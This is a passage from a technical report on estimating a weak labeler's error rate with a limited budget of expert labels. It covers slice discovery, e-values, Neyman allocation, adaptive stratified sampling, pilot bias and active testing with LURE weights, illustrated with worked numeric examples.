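Language models can now propose patterns too, and their proposals need the same checks. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to look for patterns in the behavior of other models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. With several existing search methods that relied on the agents' own judgment, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false. Keeping half the queries for fresh tests lowered that rate to around the 10% target, but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.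 These patterns were in generated text and images, so the figures may not carry over to label errors.

Madras and colleagues measure evidence with e-values, which let a team look at results as they arrive. For a flagged slice, a simple version starts with a score of 1. Each wrong weak label multiplies the score by 0.25/0.085, or about 2.9, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.75/0.915, or about 0.82. In a slice with an 8.5% error rate, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. In a slice with a 25% error rate, the score reaches 20 after about 30 labels on average.

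The score a slice needs to pass depends on how many slices pass together. If the team tests ten slices and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%, a slice that passes alone needs a score of 100. If five pass, each needs only 20. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, doesn't require the team to set the number of candidates in advance, and it made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same 10% limit.

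### When the slice is worse than the concept behind it

Fresh labels can still mislead if they come from the wrong set of items. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices of an image model's results to 15 computer science students with machine-learning experience. For each slice, the students described the kind of photo on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Johnson and colleagues then gathered images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole object class.

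By that demanding standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. Slices that looked coherent were no more reliable. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

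Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods are working as designed. A search for high error can select the failures within a concept and leave out most of the successes.

Suppose 2,000 items in the running example contain a double negative, and 170 of them have wrong weak labels, which is the average rate of 8.5%. A slice discovery method returns 60 of these items, 50 of them wrong. Every item in the slice contains a double negative, and the slice's error rate is 83%. But the other 1,940 items with double negatives have an error rate of only about 6%, so a team that bought labels for all of them would find far fewer errors than the slice's rate suggests.

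The team should turn the slice into a rule that applies to every item, then choose items for new expert labels at random from all those the rule covers. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies such a rule by having a language model answer a yes-or-no question about each item. In its example, a keyword search for comments related to Muslims missed relevant comments about Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which the language model found. The language model will misplace some items, but the random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of the weak supervisor's error rate on the items it selected.

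### Asking people which items belong

People can also decide which items belong to a slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize a slice's members and used it to choose the items where a person's judgment would improve it most. They tested this on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, which has labels for toxicity and for membership in various slices.

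For a slice called "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available membership labels. The result depended heavily on the setup. With a simpler classifier and different features, accuracy on some slices about people's reactions, including "disagree", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. The same setup needed only a few hundred labels to recognize slices such as "female" and "christian" with high accuracy, probably because their vocabulary is more distinctive. Accuracy can also be misleading when a slice is small. If 15% of items belonged to the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate.

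The 250 labels recorded whether a comment belonged to the slice, so none was a gold label in this report's sense. The method assumed that the correct toxicity labels were already known. A team with weak labels would still need gold labels to learn the slice's error rate. But judging membership may not require an expert, so the team could save gold labels for items where the correct answer is in doubt.

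### Redrawing the boundaries midway

As gold labels come in, the team may want to split a slice, merge two or move a boundary. These changes are safe for the estimate of overall accuracy if each gold label keeps the weight from the sampling probability the team recorded when it selected the item.

Outside the flagged slice, the 10 errors found in 200 checks give an estimate of 4,500 errors among 90,000 items. Suppose a flexible clustering method draws a new slice of 1,800 items that includes all 10 errors and none of the 190 items whose labels were found correct. If the team recalculates the error rates within the new boundaries, the new slice appears to have a 100% error rate and the other 88,200 items appear to have no errors. The estimate for the 90,000 items falls from 4,500 errors to 1,800, and the estimated error rate for the whole dataset falls from 8.5% to 5.8%.

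The weak labels did not change, but the new boundary depended on which items the experts happened to have checked. With the original weights, the 10 errors still count as 4,500 wherever the boundary is drawn, but they cannot be used to estimate the new slice's error rate. That estimate requires fresh expert labels from inside the slice.

Boundaries drawn without the gold labels do not have this problem. The team can redraw them at any time using text length, embeddings or the weak supervisor's confidence. For example, Repantis and colleagues split questions into long and short at the median length, which they calculated without looking at errors.

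If the team wants to learn from the errors, it can work in two rounds. It uses labels from the first round to redraw the slice boundaries, and labels from the second to measure the error rate inside them. If every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection in each round, each round also gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy. The team can average the two estimates as long as it fixes their weights in advance.

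The same expert labels can be used to choose a slice's boundary and to test it if the boundary can move only along a ranking fixed beforehand. Candès and colleagues rank items by the AI labeler's uncertainty and use one weighted sample of gold labels both to estimate the errors below each possible cutoff and to choose the cutoff. Raising the cutoff can only add errors below it, so the guarantee depends on the estimate being sound only at the cutoff where the true error first exceeds the limit. Clusters in an embedding have no such order, and a boundary that can be drawn around individual errors needs new labels to test it.

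## How should labels be divided among slices to estimate overall accuracy?

After fixing the region boundaries, the team divides any overlapping flagged slices into non-overlapping strata and decides how many gold labels each stratum gets. The weighted estimate of overall accuracy is unbiased for any allocation that is chosen in advance and gives every stratum some labels, but the allocation affects how far a single estimate is likely to be from the true accuracy.

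### The best split when the error rates are known

Take one random item from stratum $h$. Its weak label is wrong with probability $p_h$, so the outcome has variance $\sigma_h^2 = p_h(1-p_h)$. Averaging $n_h$ such outcomes divides the variance by $n_h$, and weighting the average by the stratum's share $W_h$ multiplies it by $W_h^2$. Draws in different strata are independent, so the variances add up:

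$$V = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

(Sampling without replacement shrinks each term slightly, by the fraction of the stratum that the experts have checked. With one item in a hundred checked, this hardly matters.)

One more label in stratum $h$ lowers $V$ by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. If a label would do more good in one stratum than in another, the team should move it there. No such move remains once $W_h\sigma_h/n_h$ is the same everywhere, which gives

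$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_j W_j\,\sigma_j}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_h W_h\,\sigma_h\Big)^2.$$

Neyman allocation assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its share of the dataset times its standard deviation. In the running example, that product is $0.1 \times 0.490 = 0.049$ for the flagged slice and $0.9 \times 0.218 = 0.196$ for everything else. The ratio is one to four, so the flagged slice gets 200 of the 1,000 labels.

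| Labels in the slice | Labels elsewhere | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.94 points |
| 100 (proportional to size) | 900 | 0.82 points |
| 200 (Neyman) | 800 | 0.78 points |
| 300 | 700 | 0.79 points |
| 500 | 500 | 0.90 points |
| 800 | 200 | 1.40 points |

A simple random sample of 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.88 points. In a stratified sample, the standard error changes little near the best allocation, so the team can come close to the minimum without accurate error rates. If it guessed that the slice had a 20% error rate instead of 40%, it would send 169 labels there, and the standard error would still round to 0.78 points.

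A high error rate does not in itself call for many labels. If 95% of the weak labels in the slice were wrong, Neyman allocation would send it only 100 labels, half as many as at 40%. A stratum with 95% errors has the same variance as one with 5%, since $0.95 \times 0.05$ is the same product either way. In both cases nearly every gold label gives the same result, and a few of them pin the rate down. The variance peaks at an error rate of 50%, where each outcome is hardest to predict. (For correcting errors, of course, the 95% slice would be far more valuable.)

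### Where an unequal split pays

Dividing the dataset into strata helps when their error rates differ. Departing from proportional sampling helps further only when their standard deviations differ. For yes-or-no errors, the standard deviation changes slowly with the error rate. It is 0.50 at an error rate of 50%, 0.40 at 20%, 0.30 at 10%, 0.22 at 5% and 0.10 at 1%. Strata with error rates of 20% and 50% should therefore get similar numbers of labels per item.

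In the running example, Neyman allocation needs about 10% fewer labels than proportional sampling for the same precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar reduction for a related problem, in which an automatic judge rates everything and humans review a sample. Unequal sampling cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% with two strata, one where the judge's scores explained 80% of the variation in human ratings and one where they explained 10%.

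The gain from Neyman allocation grows when a large part of the dataset is almost free of errors. Suppose the 90,000 items outside the slice consist of 30,000 with a 13% error rate and 60,000 with a 1% error rate, which still makes 4,500 errors. Proportional sampling with three strata has a standard error of 0.80 points. Neyman allocation assigns 234 labels to the slice, 481 to the middle stratum and 285 to the clean one, which reduces the standard error to 0.66 points. It therefore needs 31% fewer labels than proportional sampling for the same precision. Most of that saving comes from recognizing the clean stratum rather than the flagged slice.

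Giving every stratum the same number of labels can make the estimate less accurate than a plain random sample would. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on which the model was right 80.5% of the time. The strata were levels of the model's stated confidence, and some held very few answers. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points for equal numbers per stratum, 2.46 for proportional sampling and 2.41 for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points for a plain random sample of 200.

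The same paper gives another reason to stay near proportional sampling. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error in the estimate even when the error rates are unknown, and the bound is tightest when each slice's share of the labels is proportional to its size. The bound is loose, however. In the running example, it guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate is within about 4.3 points of the true value under proportional sampling and 4.4 under Neyman allocation, while the variance formula suggests about 1.6 and 1.5.

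A split that suits the overall estimate may give a poor estimate for any one slice. If the flagged slice had only 1,000 items, Neyman allocation would give it about 22 labels, and the standard error of its own error rate would be around 10 percentage points. When labels take longer in some strata than in others, the best number of labels for stratum $h$ is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}$, where $c_h$ is the time one label takes. A stratum whose items take four times as long to label should therefore get half as many labels, relative to the other strata, as it would if all items took the same time.

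### Learning the split while labeling

Nobody knows the standard deviations at the outset. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, treat the problem as one of exploration: each label both improves the estimate and shows where later labels would do the most good. They start from the exact gain of one more label in stratum $h$,

$$\frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h} - \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h+1} = \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

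If the standard deviations were known, the team could place each label where this gain is largest. This greedy rule gives the best whole-number split because each additional label in a stratum brings a smaller gain than the last. In the running example, with 100 labels in the slice and 900 elsewhere, the next label reduces the variance five times as much in the slice as elsewhere. With 200 and 800, the two gains are within 1% of each other.

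The Explore-then-Commit algorithm first spends a fixed fraction of the budget on pilot labels, divided equally among all $k$ strata. It estimates each stratum's variance from the pilot labels alone, then allocates the remaining labels by the greedy rule without updating those estimates. If a stratum's pilot labels all agree, the algorithm estimates zero variance and therefore zero gain from labeling more, so it gives that stratum no further labels. For example, with 1,000 labels, ten strata and a fifth of the budget for exploration, each stratum gets 20 pilot labels, and a stratum with a 5% error rate has a 36% chance of showing no errors among them.

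The upper-confidence-bound algorithm starts with two labels per stratum and keeps updating. It replaces the estimated variance in the greedy rule with an optimistic one:

$$\frac{W_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}\left(\hat\sigma_h^2 + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_h}}\right).$$

The added term is large for a stratum with few labels, so a stratum can still receive more labels even if its first few show no errors. The constant $c$ must be chosen carefully. With $c = 1$ and a budget of 1,000, the added term exceeds 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no error can have, until a stratum has 110 labels. With ten equal strata, the budget would run out before the estimates had much influence. Yu and colleagues used a smaller added term in their experiments.

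Regret, the expected variance minus the variance of the best split, is at most of order $k\log n/n^2$ for both algorithms. There is a proven lower bound of order $k/n^2$, so neither can be improved by much more than a factor of $\log n$. The variance is of order $1/n$, so the excess as a fraction of the total shrinks roughly like $k\log n/n$. With 1,000 labels, that expression is 0.07 for ten strata and 0.69 for a hundred. The theorems do not specify the constants, so these values are not forecasts, but they suggest why a small budget cannot support many strata.

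The crude algorithm matches the careful one in order of magnitude because the curve in the table is flat. A small mistake in the split increases the loss by only about the square of the mistake's size, and later labels can often correct it. The proof of the lower bound uses strata with equal sizes and equal standard deviations. Proportional sampling is already optimal for these strata, so a rule that learns the split cannot do better and may do worse.

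The results rest on four assumptions. Losses lie between 0 and 1, the number of strata is small compared with $n/\log n$, no stratum is vastly larger than another, and every stratum's variance stays above some positive minimum. Yu and colleagues say that any fixed dataset meets the last condition and that their main results hold without it. But a stratum with no wrong labels has zero variance, and their written proof compares logarithms of true and estimated standard deviations, which breaks down when an estimate is zero. An unequal split can also help most when strata are large and almost clean.

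Their regret also omits the bias that can arise from pooling all the labels when the design is adaptive, because the label counts then depend on the outcomes. It applies the variance formula to the algorithm's final label counts as if they had been fixed beforehand.

In simulations with ten strata whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90%, the upper-confidence-bound algorithm usually had the lowest variance of the rules that did not know the true standard deviations. Explore-then-Commit did well with small budgets but performed more like ordinary random sampling as the budget grew. A greedy rule that updated its estimates but had no optimistic term did worst, because it often settled on one stratum early. Results were similar for an ImageNet classifier, with images divided into ten equal strata by confidence, and the advantage over random sampling shrank in larger samples.

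Researchers running randomized experiments face the same problem when they divide people between treatment and control. Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023), in *CLIP-OGD*, named the excess over the best fixed split "Neyman regret". Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Sigmoid-FTRL*, trace the optimal split to Jerzy Neyman in 1934 and the problem of learning it during the experiment to Herbert Robbins in 1952. They prove that if outcomes can come in any order, the excess cannot in general shrink faster than $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of people. Earlier work had achieved a faster rate, $\log(T)/T$, for independent random draws. A team that samples at random from a finished dataset is close to that easier case, but one that must label items as they arrive may not be.

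#### Drawing the variances at random

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) handles uncertainty about each stratum's variance with random draws instead of an optimistic term. Once every stratum has at least two labels, the method keeps a probability distribution over each stratum's variance. Before each new label, it draws one variance per stratum from these distributions, computes the gain from labeling each stratum, and picks the stratum with the largest gain. A stratum with few labels has a wide distribution, so its drawn variance is sometimes high enough for it to be picked again. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the split converges to Neyman allocation, again assuming positive variances, but they give no bound on the regret at a particular budget.

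One of the tests resembles the problem of weak labels. It has 100,000 items in five strata, ranging from 50,000 items with a 2% error rate to 1,000 items with a 35% error rate. The table shows mean squared error relative to a rule that uses the true standard deviations, for budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels.

| Rule | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 |
| Version of CLIP-OGD for several strata | 1.17 to 1.32 |
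| Equal numbers per stratum | 1.36 to 1.49 |
| Pilot, then Neyman formula | 3.8 to 38 |
| Greedy rule with plain estimates | 4.7 to 79 |

The last two rules fail because a small pilot often finds no errors in a large stratum, which then gets no more labels however large the budget becomes. A few more pilot labels can solve this for continuous measurements. In a separate test with bell-shaped data, raising the pilot from two to five labels per stratum made the greedy rule perform as well as the ideal. Five labels can still be too few when each label records only whether there was an error, because five labels from a stratum with a 5% error rate show no errors 77% of the time.

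The comparison leaves out proportional sampling, which requires no pilot or updating. Its relative squared error, calculated from the sizes and error rates of the five strata, is 1.14, the same as TS-Neyman's worst result.

TS-Neyman outperformed proportional sampling on CivilComments, a set of online comments divided into fifths by a text classifier's confidence. The classifier's error rate ranged from 31% in the least confident fifth to 2% in the most confident. Because the strata were equal in size, proportional sampling gave each the same number of labels, and TS-Neyman's squared error was 7% to 14% lower. With 2,000 labels, TS-Neyman sent an average of 695 to the least confident fifth, close to the ideal of 703, while the plain greedy rule sent 1,506. However, TS-Neyman needs each verdict before it can choose the next item, and experts usually work in batches. Morikawa and colleagues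 list batches and delayed answers among the conditions that could upset its early choices.

### How a pilot can hide errors

Suppose a team collects 10 pilot labels from a stratum with a 5% error rate. With probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%, none of them shows an error, and the team collects no more labels there. Otherwise it collects 90 more. In either case, it reports the share of errors among all the stratum's labels.

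After a clean pilot, the estimate is zero. In the other 40% of cases, it is the total number of errors in the pilot and the later batch, divided by 100. Averaged over all cases, the pilot contributes 0.5 errors and the later batch contributes $0.40 \times 4.5 = 1.8$. The pooled estimate therefore averages $(0.5 + 1.8)/100$, or 2.3%, less than half the true rate. If the 90,000 items outside the flagged slice were estimated this way, the estimated error rate of the whole dataset would average 6.1% instead of 8.5%.

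Every label in this example is correct and every draw is random. The bias comes from the weights, because a clean pilot counts for all of the estimate and a pilot with errors counts for a tenth of it. *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs* (2016) gives a general formula. If an estimate combines a first-stage average $Y_1$ and a second-stage average with weights $w$ and $1-w$, and $w$ depends on $Y_1$, then

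$$\text{bias} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(w(Y_1),\,Y_1\big).$$

In the example, the covariance is −2.7 percentage points. It is negative because a pilot with fewer errors gets more weight. In a stratum with a 95% error rate, the bias would be positive, and the estimated error rate would average 97.7%. Weak supervisors are right more than half the time in most strata, so a team that pools its pilot labels will tend to overstate the supervisor's accuracy.

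#### Remedies

A minimum quota reduces the bias. If a pilot with no errors led to 40 more labels instead of none, the pooled estimate would average 4.7%. Some bias remains, because a pilot with no errors still has more weight than one with errors.

Another remedy is to keep small samples from producing extreme variance estimates, most simply by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label to each stratum before computing its standard deviation. Ten clean labels then give 0.28 instead of zero, and ten labels with one error give 0.37. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proposes a more principled method for experiments with a pilot and a main wave. It computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and uses the midpoint in Neyman's formula. For ten clean labels, a standard exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.46, and its midpoint, 0.23, happens to be close to the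 true 0.22.

Yamin tested this kind of cautious rule in simulations of nine designs modeled on field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the ordinary Neyman formula had an infinite average loss in six of them, because it assigns no one in the main wave to a group whose pilot outcomes are all the same. The default split, which ignores the pilot, never had a variance more than 5.6% above the best possible, and the cautious rule was never appreciably worse than that default. For a budget of $n$, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$, or 100 labels out of 1,000.

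Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split, even when the main wave is very large. This happens when the groups have similar variances or when rare, extreme outcomes dominate. Uncommon labeling errors fit the second case well. Kurtosis, the usual measure of extreme outcomes, is 3 for a bell curve and 18 for an error that occurs 5% of the time.

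Smoothing and quotas reduce the bias, but fixing the weights of the two batches in advance removes it. The pilot might count for 10% of a stratum's estimate and the later labels for 90%, whatever the pilot shows. Every stratum must then get some later labels, and if a stratum gets only two because its pilot found no errors, those two count for 90% of its estimate. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) uses fixed weights to estimate how many patients with a condition an algorithm has missed. If the initial chart review does not trigger a change in the sampling, the later reviews are a simple random sample and the combined figure equals the ordinary estimate.

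The team can also use the pilot only to decide how to divide the remaining labels among slices, and leave it out of the estimate. That estimate is also unbiased, but if the pilot used a fifth of the budget, the variance rises by about a quarter.

### A test with complete human labels

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared most of these options on data that already had human labels. They hid the labels, revealed only the quarter selected by each procedure, and measured how far the resulting estimate was from the average of all the human labels. Pilot labels counted toward that quarter.

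Nineteen of the cases are question-answering systems that each answered the same 1,000 questions and cited evidence. Humans had judged whether the evidence supported each answer, and an automatic score predicted that judgment. The other eight, called preference configurations, come from three datasets in which people chose between two responses, and two language models acting as judges provided the scores. The reference procedure sorts items into ten strata by automatic score, samples from each stratum in proportion to its size, and computes the weighted average of the human labels.

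That simple procedure achieved much of the available gain. Without score strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher in the preference configurations and 1.5 to 3 times as high for most of the question-answering systems. The benefit vanished when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores.

Prediction correction adjusts the estimate when the sampled items happen to have unusually high or low automatic scores. In tests without strata, it lowered the squared error by 4% to 38% in the preference configurations. After the items were divided into ten strata, even the best fixed linear correction, chosen using all the human labels, lowered the error by only 1% to 5%. Corrections fitted to the purchased labels often did not lower it at all. Strata and corrections use the same signal, so a team that uses one has little to gain from adding the other.

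#### Splits based on scores alone

Automatic scores can also help estimate where human labels will vary, without a pilot. Liu and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities and calculated the standard deviation they implied for each stratum. Neyman allocation with these values lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The changes ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

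The largest gain came where five of the ten strata had no variation in their human labels, so labels in those strata were wasted. The largest loss came from the stratum with the highest scores. Because nearly all of those scores were close to 1, the rule treated the answers as almost certainly correct and cut the stratum's quota from 25 labels to five, but humans accepted only 77% of the answers. A weak supervisor that is confidently wrong would cause the same problem. Making the scores less extreme before using them reduced the error in 20 of the 27 cases, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

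#### Splits learned from a pilot

The pilot designs used a fifth of the label budget for a first batch, divided among strata in proportion to their size. The learned rule then set each stratum's share of the remaining labels based on how much the human labels varied around the automatic scores, with a square root to moderate the differences. Liu and colleagues combined the same labels in several ways. Pooling averages all labels in a stratum, while the composite estimate uses fixed weights. The completion estimate counts each pilot item only for itself and uses the later labels to represent the rest of the stratum.

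With pooling, the learned quotas gave a lower squared error than proportional sampling without a pilot for 14 of the 19 systems. They did so for one system with the composite estimate and for none with completion. Pooling introduced a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points but reduced variance enough that its squared error was usually lower. With pooling, however, quotas based on scores alone beat the learned quotas for all 19 systems.

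Averaging the learned and score-based quotas reversed that result. The pooled estimate then had a lower squared error than the score-based procedure for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7%. Averaging helped in only one of the eight preference configurations, by just over 1%. This is evidence that limited use of a pilot can work, but not that it will work on a new dataset.

The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. The 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time under the compromise, compared with 94% to 95% under the score-based procedure. Bias explains only part of the shortfall, because coverage was also low, at 85% to 93%, with the unbiased composite estimate and the original learned quotas. The estimated variances were right on average, but their median was 55% to 75% of the true value. A few large overestimates balanced many underestimates,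 so most intervals were too narrow. When errors are rare, the labels in a stratum with only two or three of them often all agree, and that stratum then adds zero to the estimated variance.

#### Robust active inference

Liu and colleagues also tested methods that select single items instead of setting quotas. Active statistical inference favors items with uncertain scores and weights the results to compensate. A robust version uses a pilot to decide how much to rely on that uncertainty. With a budget of 250 labels, the robust version beat uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score strata for four. The ordinary version, with its label use capped, beat proportional sampling for seven.

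The robust version also controls only the expected number of labels it uses, and it used more than 250 in about 48% of runs. Adjusting for the number actually used did not change the counts. An elaborate method can therefore look better in a published comparison with plain random sampling than it would against a simple method that uses the same scores.

#### What to start from

Liu and colleagues advise teams without relevant past labels to start with proportional sampling within five to ten score strata and to skip the pilot. Smaller budgets may call for fewer strata. With 100 labels on one of the preference datasets, five score bins in each of four task groups did better than ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each. Teams with past labels from a similar task can use them to test whether an unequal split would have helped.

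The advice seems sound for weak supervision, allowing for the smaller label budget. The procedures labeled a quarter of the items, while the team in the running example can afford to label one in a hundred. In the only reported case of score-based quotas on a smaller budget, their gain over proportional sampling fell from 7% to under 3% when the budget dropped from 25% of the items to 5%. The choice of quotas also depends on whether the team wants to estimate the accuracy of one weak supervisor or choose between several. With 250 labels for each of the 19 systems, score-based quotas gave better estimates for most systems but picked the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

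A flagged slice gives the team a reason to depart slightly from proportional sampling. It can assign 200 labels to the slice and 800 to the rest of the dataset, fixing those numbers before it sees any verdicts to avoid pilot bias. If the slice does have a 40% error rate, the standard error falls from 0.82 to 0.78 points. If the slice has the same 5% error rate as everything else, the standard error rises only from 0.69 to 0.71 points, because the rest of the dataset keeps 800 of the 900 labels it would have had under proportional sampling.

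## How does active testing choose single items without biasing the estimate?

Stratified sampling treats all the items in a stratum alike. If a model can predict which individual items the weak supervisor probably got wrong, grouping them into a few strata discards some of that information. Active testing gives each item its own chance of selection, updates those chances as the experts' labels come in, and weights each label so that the unequal chances don't bias the estimate.

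### The loop

The method introduced in *Active Testing* relies on a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct label of each item. A team that wants to measure its weak supervisor with $M$ gold labels repeats four steps $M$ times:

1. For every item without a gold label, the surrogate predicts the loss. For yes-or-no labels, this is the probability that the weak label is wrong.
2. A random draw picks one item, with probabilities proportional to the predicted losses.
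3. An expert labels the item. The team records whether the weak label was wrong and what probability the item had in that draw.
4. The team retrains the surrogate with the new gold label included.

The last step, updating the surrogate, is optional. Experts who work in batches can label fifty items while the surrogate stays the same, because the final formula needs only the probability of each draw.

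The draw has to be random, but a team that has a ranking of suspicious items can still use it by following the ranking most of the time and picking uniformly at random the rest of the time.

### Where the weights come from

The weighting formulas for ordinary unequal sampling use each item's overall chance of selection. In active testing, nobody can calculate that chance, because it depends on verdicts the experts have not yet given. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, avoid this problem by treating each draw as a separate estimate of the error rate, given everything that came before it.

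Suppose the experts have labeled $m-1$ items, and the next draw picks item $i_m$ from the rest with probability $q_m(i_m)$. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the weak label on item $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimate from this draw is

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m} \ell_{i_t} \;+\; \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N\,q_m(i_m)}.$$

The sum counts the errors that the experts have already found, and the other term estimates how many remain. Each unlabeled item $i$ is drawn with probability $q_m(i)$ and contributes $\ell_i/(N q_m(i))$ when drawn, so its average contribution is $\ell_i/N$, which is its share of the error rate. The average of $a_m$ is therefore the true error rate, regardless of the earlier verdicts and how they shaped the probabilities.

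A combination of such estimates is also unbiased if the team fixes their weights in advance, which is the same remedy that removes the bias from a pilot. A plain average would work, but it gives early labels slightly more weight than late ones, even when every draw is uniform. LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, uses fixed weights that remove this imbalance. At draw $m$ there are $N-m+1$ items left, so $r_m = (N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)$ is the chosen item's probability relative to a uniform draw. After some algebra, the estimate becomes

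$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{r_m} - 1\right).$$

If the item was twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, the bracket equals $-\tfrac12$ and pulls the weight below 1. If the draw was uniform, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. The fraction in front shrinks the correction when the experts label most of the dataset, because little is left to estimate. In the running example, with 1,000 labels for 100,000 items, the fraction is between 0.99 and 1, so the weight is close to $1/(N q_m)$.

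Ordinary importance weights, $1/(N q_m)$, would slightly bias the estimate here. Each draw covers only the unlabeled items, so later estimates would leave out the errors already found.

The proof requires every unlabeled item to keep some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if sampling excludes a set of items, the estimate is too low by exactly those items' contribution to the error rate. If the team confined active testing to the flagged slice, its estimates would center on 4% instead of 8.5%, because the 4,500 errors elsewhere would count as zero.

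### Four items and one draw

Suppose the weak labels on the first and last of four items are wrong, so the true error rate is 0.5. The surrogate predicts an error only on the first. With a single draw, the LURE weight is $1/(4q)$.

| Item | Loss | Probability | Weight | Estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

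The average is $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.5$, so the estimate is unbiased. But one time in ten, the team draws the error that the surrogate missed and gets an estimated error rate of 250%.

The team can use the result of the first draw to set the probabilities for the second without biasing the estimate. If the first draw found the error in item 1, one error remains among the other three items. The known error contributes 0.25 to $a_2$, and the remaining one contributes 0.25 on average, however the team sets the new probabilities, so $a_2$ averages 0.5. If the first draw picked item 2 instead, no errors are known and two remain, so the average is again 0.5.

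With one draw from these probabilities, the estimate has a standard error of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from a uniform draw. Averaging these probabilities with the uniform ones gives 0.475 for item 1 and 0.175 for each of the others. This lowers the largest possible estimate to 1.43 and the standard error to 0.49.

Mixing also limits how far a single error can move the estimate in larger samples. Spreading a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each draw's probability uniformly over the unlabeled items keeps every weight at or below $1/\varepsilon$. With 1,000 labels, a single error can then move the estimate by at most one percentage point if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or ten if $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

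### Which items should be more likely?

If the team knew each item's loss, it could draw each item with probability proportional to its loss. In the four-item example, items 1 and 4 would each be drawn with probability 0.5, and either would give an estimate of exactly 0.5. The team doesn't know the losses, so *Active Testing* uses the expected losses instead. For an error rate, the team draws each item with probability proportional to $p$, the predicted probability that its weak label is wrong.

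This is a poor rule for yes-or-no errors. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that when the true loss is uncertain, the root mean square of the loss is a better substitute than its average. A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the root mean square is $\sqrt{p}$.

The difference matters more than it might seem. When the experts label a small part of the dataset and the surrogate's probabilities are right, the variance of the estimate is approximately

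$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i} - R^2\right),$$

where $R$ is the true error rate. If $q_i$ is proportional to $p_i^a$, the first term in the brackets becomes $\sum_i p_i^{a}\sum_i p_i^{1-a}/N^2$, which stays the same when $a$ and $1-a$ change places. Drawing in proportion to $p$ ($a=1$) is therefore no more precise than drawing uniformly ($a=0$). The best rule lies halfway between them, at $\sqrt p$.

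*Active Testing* nevertheless reports needing fewer labels to estimate an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the surrogate overestimated the risk on easy images, which would have brought the sampling probabilities closer to the square-root rule.

Neyman allocation instead gives each stratum labels in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per item. The table shows how often each rule picks an item, relative to an item with a 5% chance of error.

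| Chance that the weak label is wrong | Proportional to $p$ | Proportional to $\sqrt p$ | Proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 19 | 4.4 | 1 |

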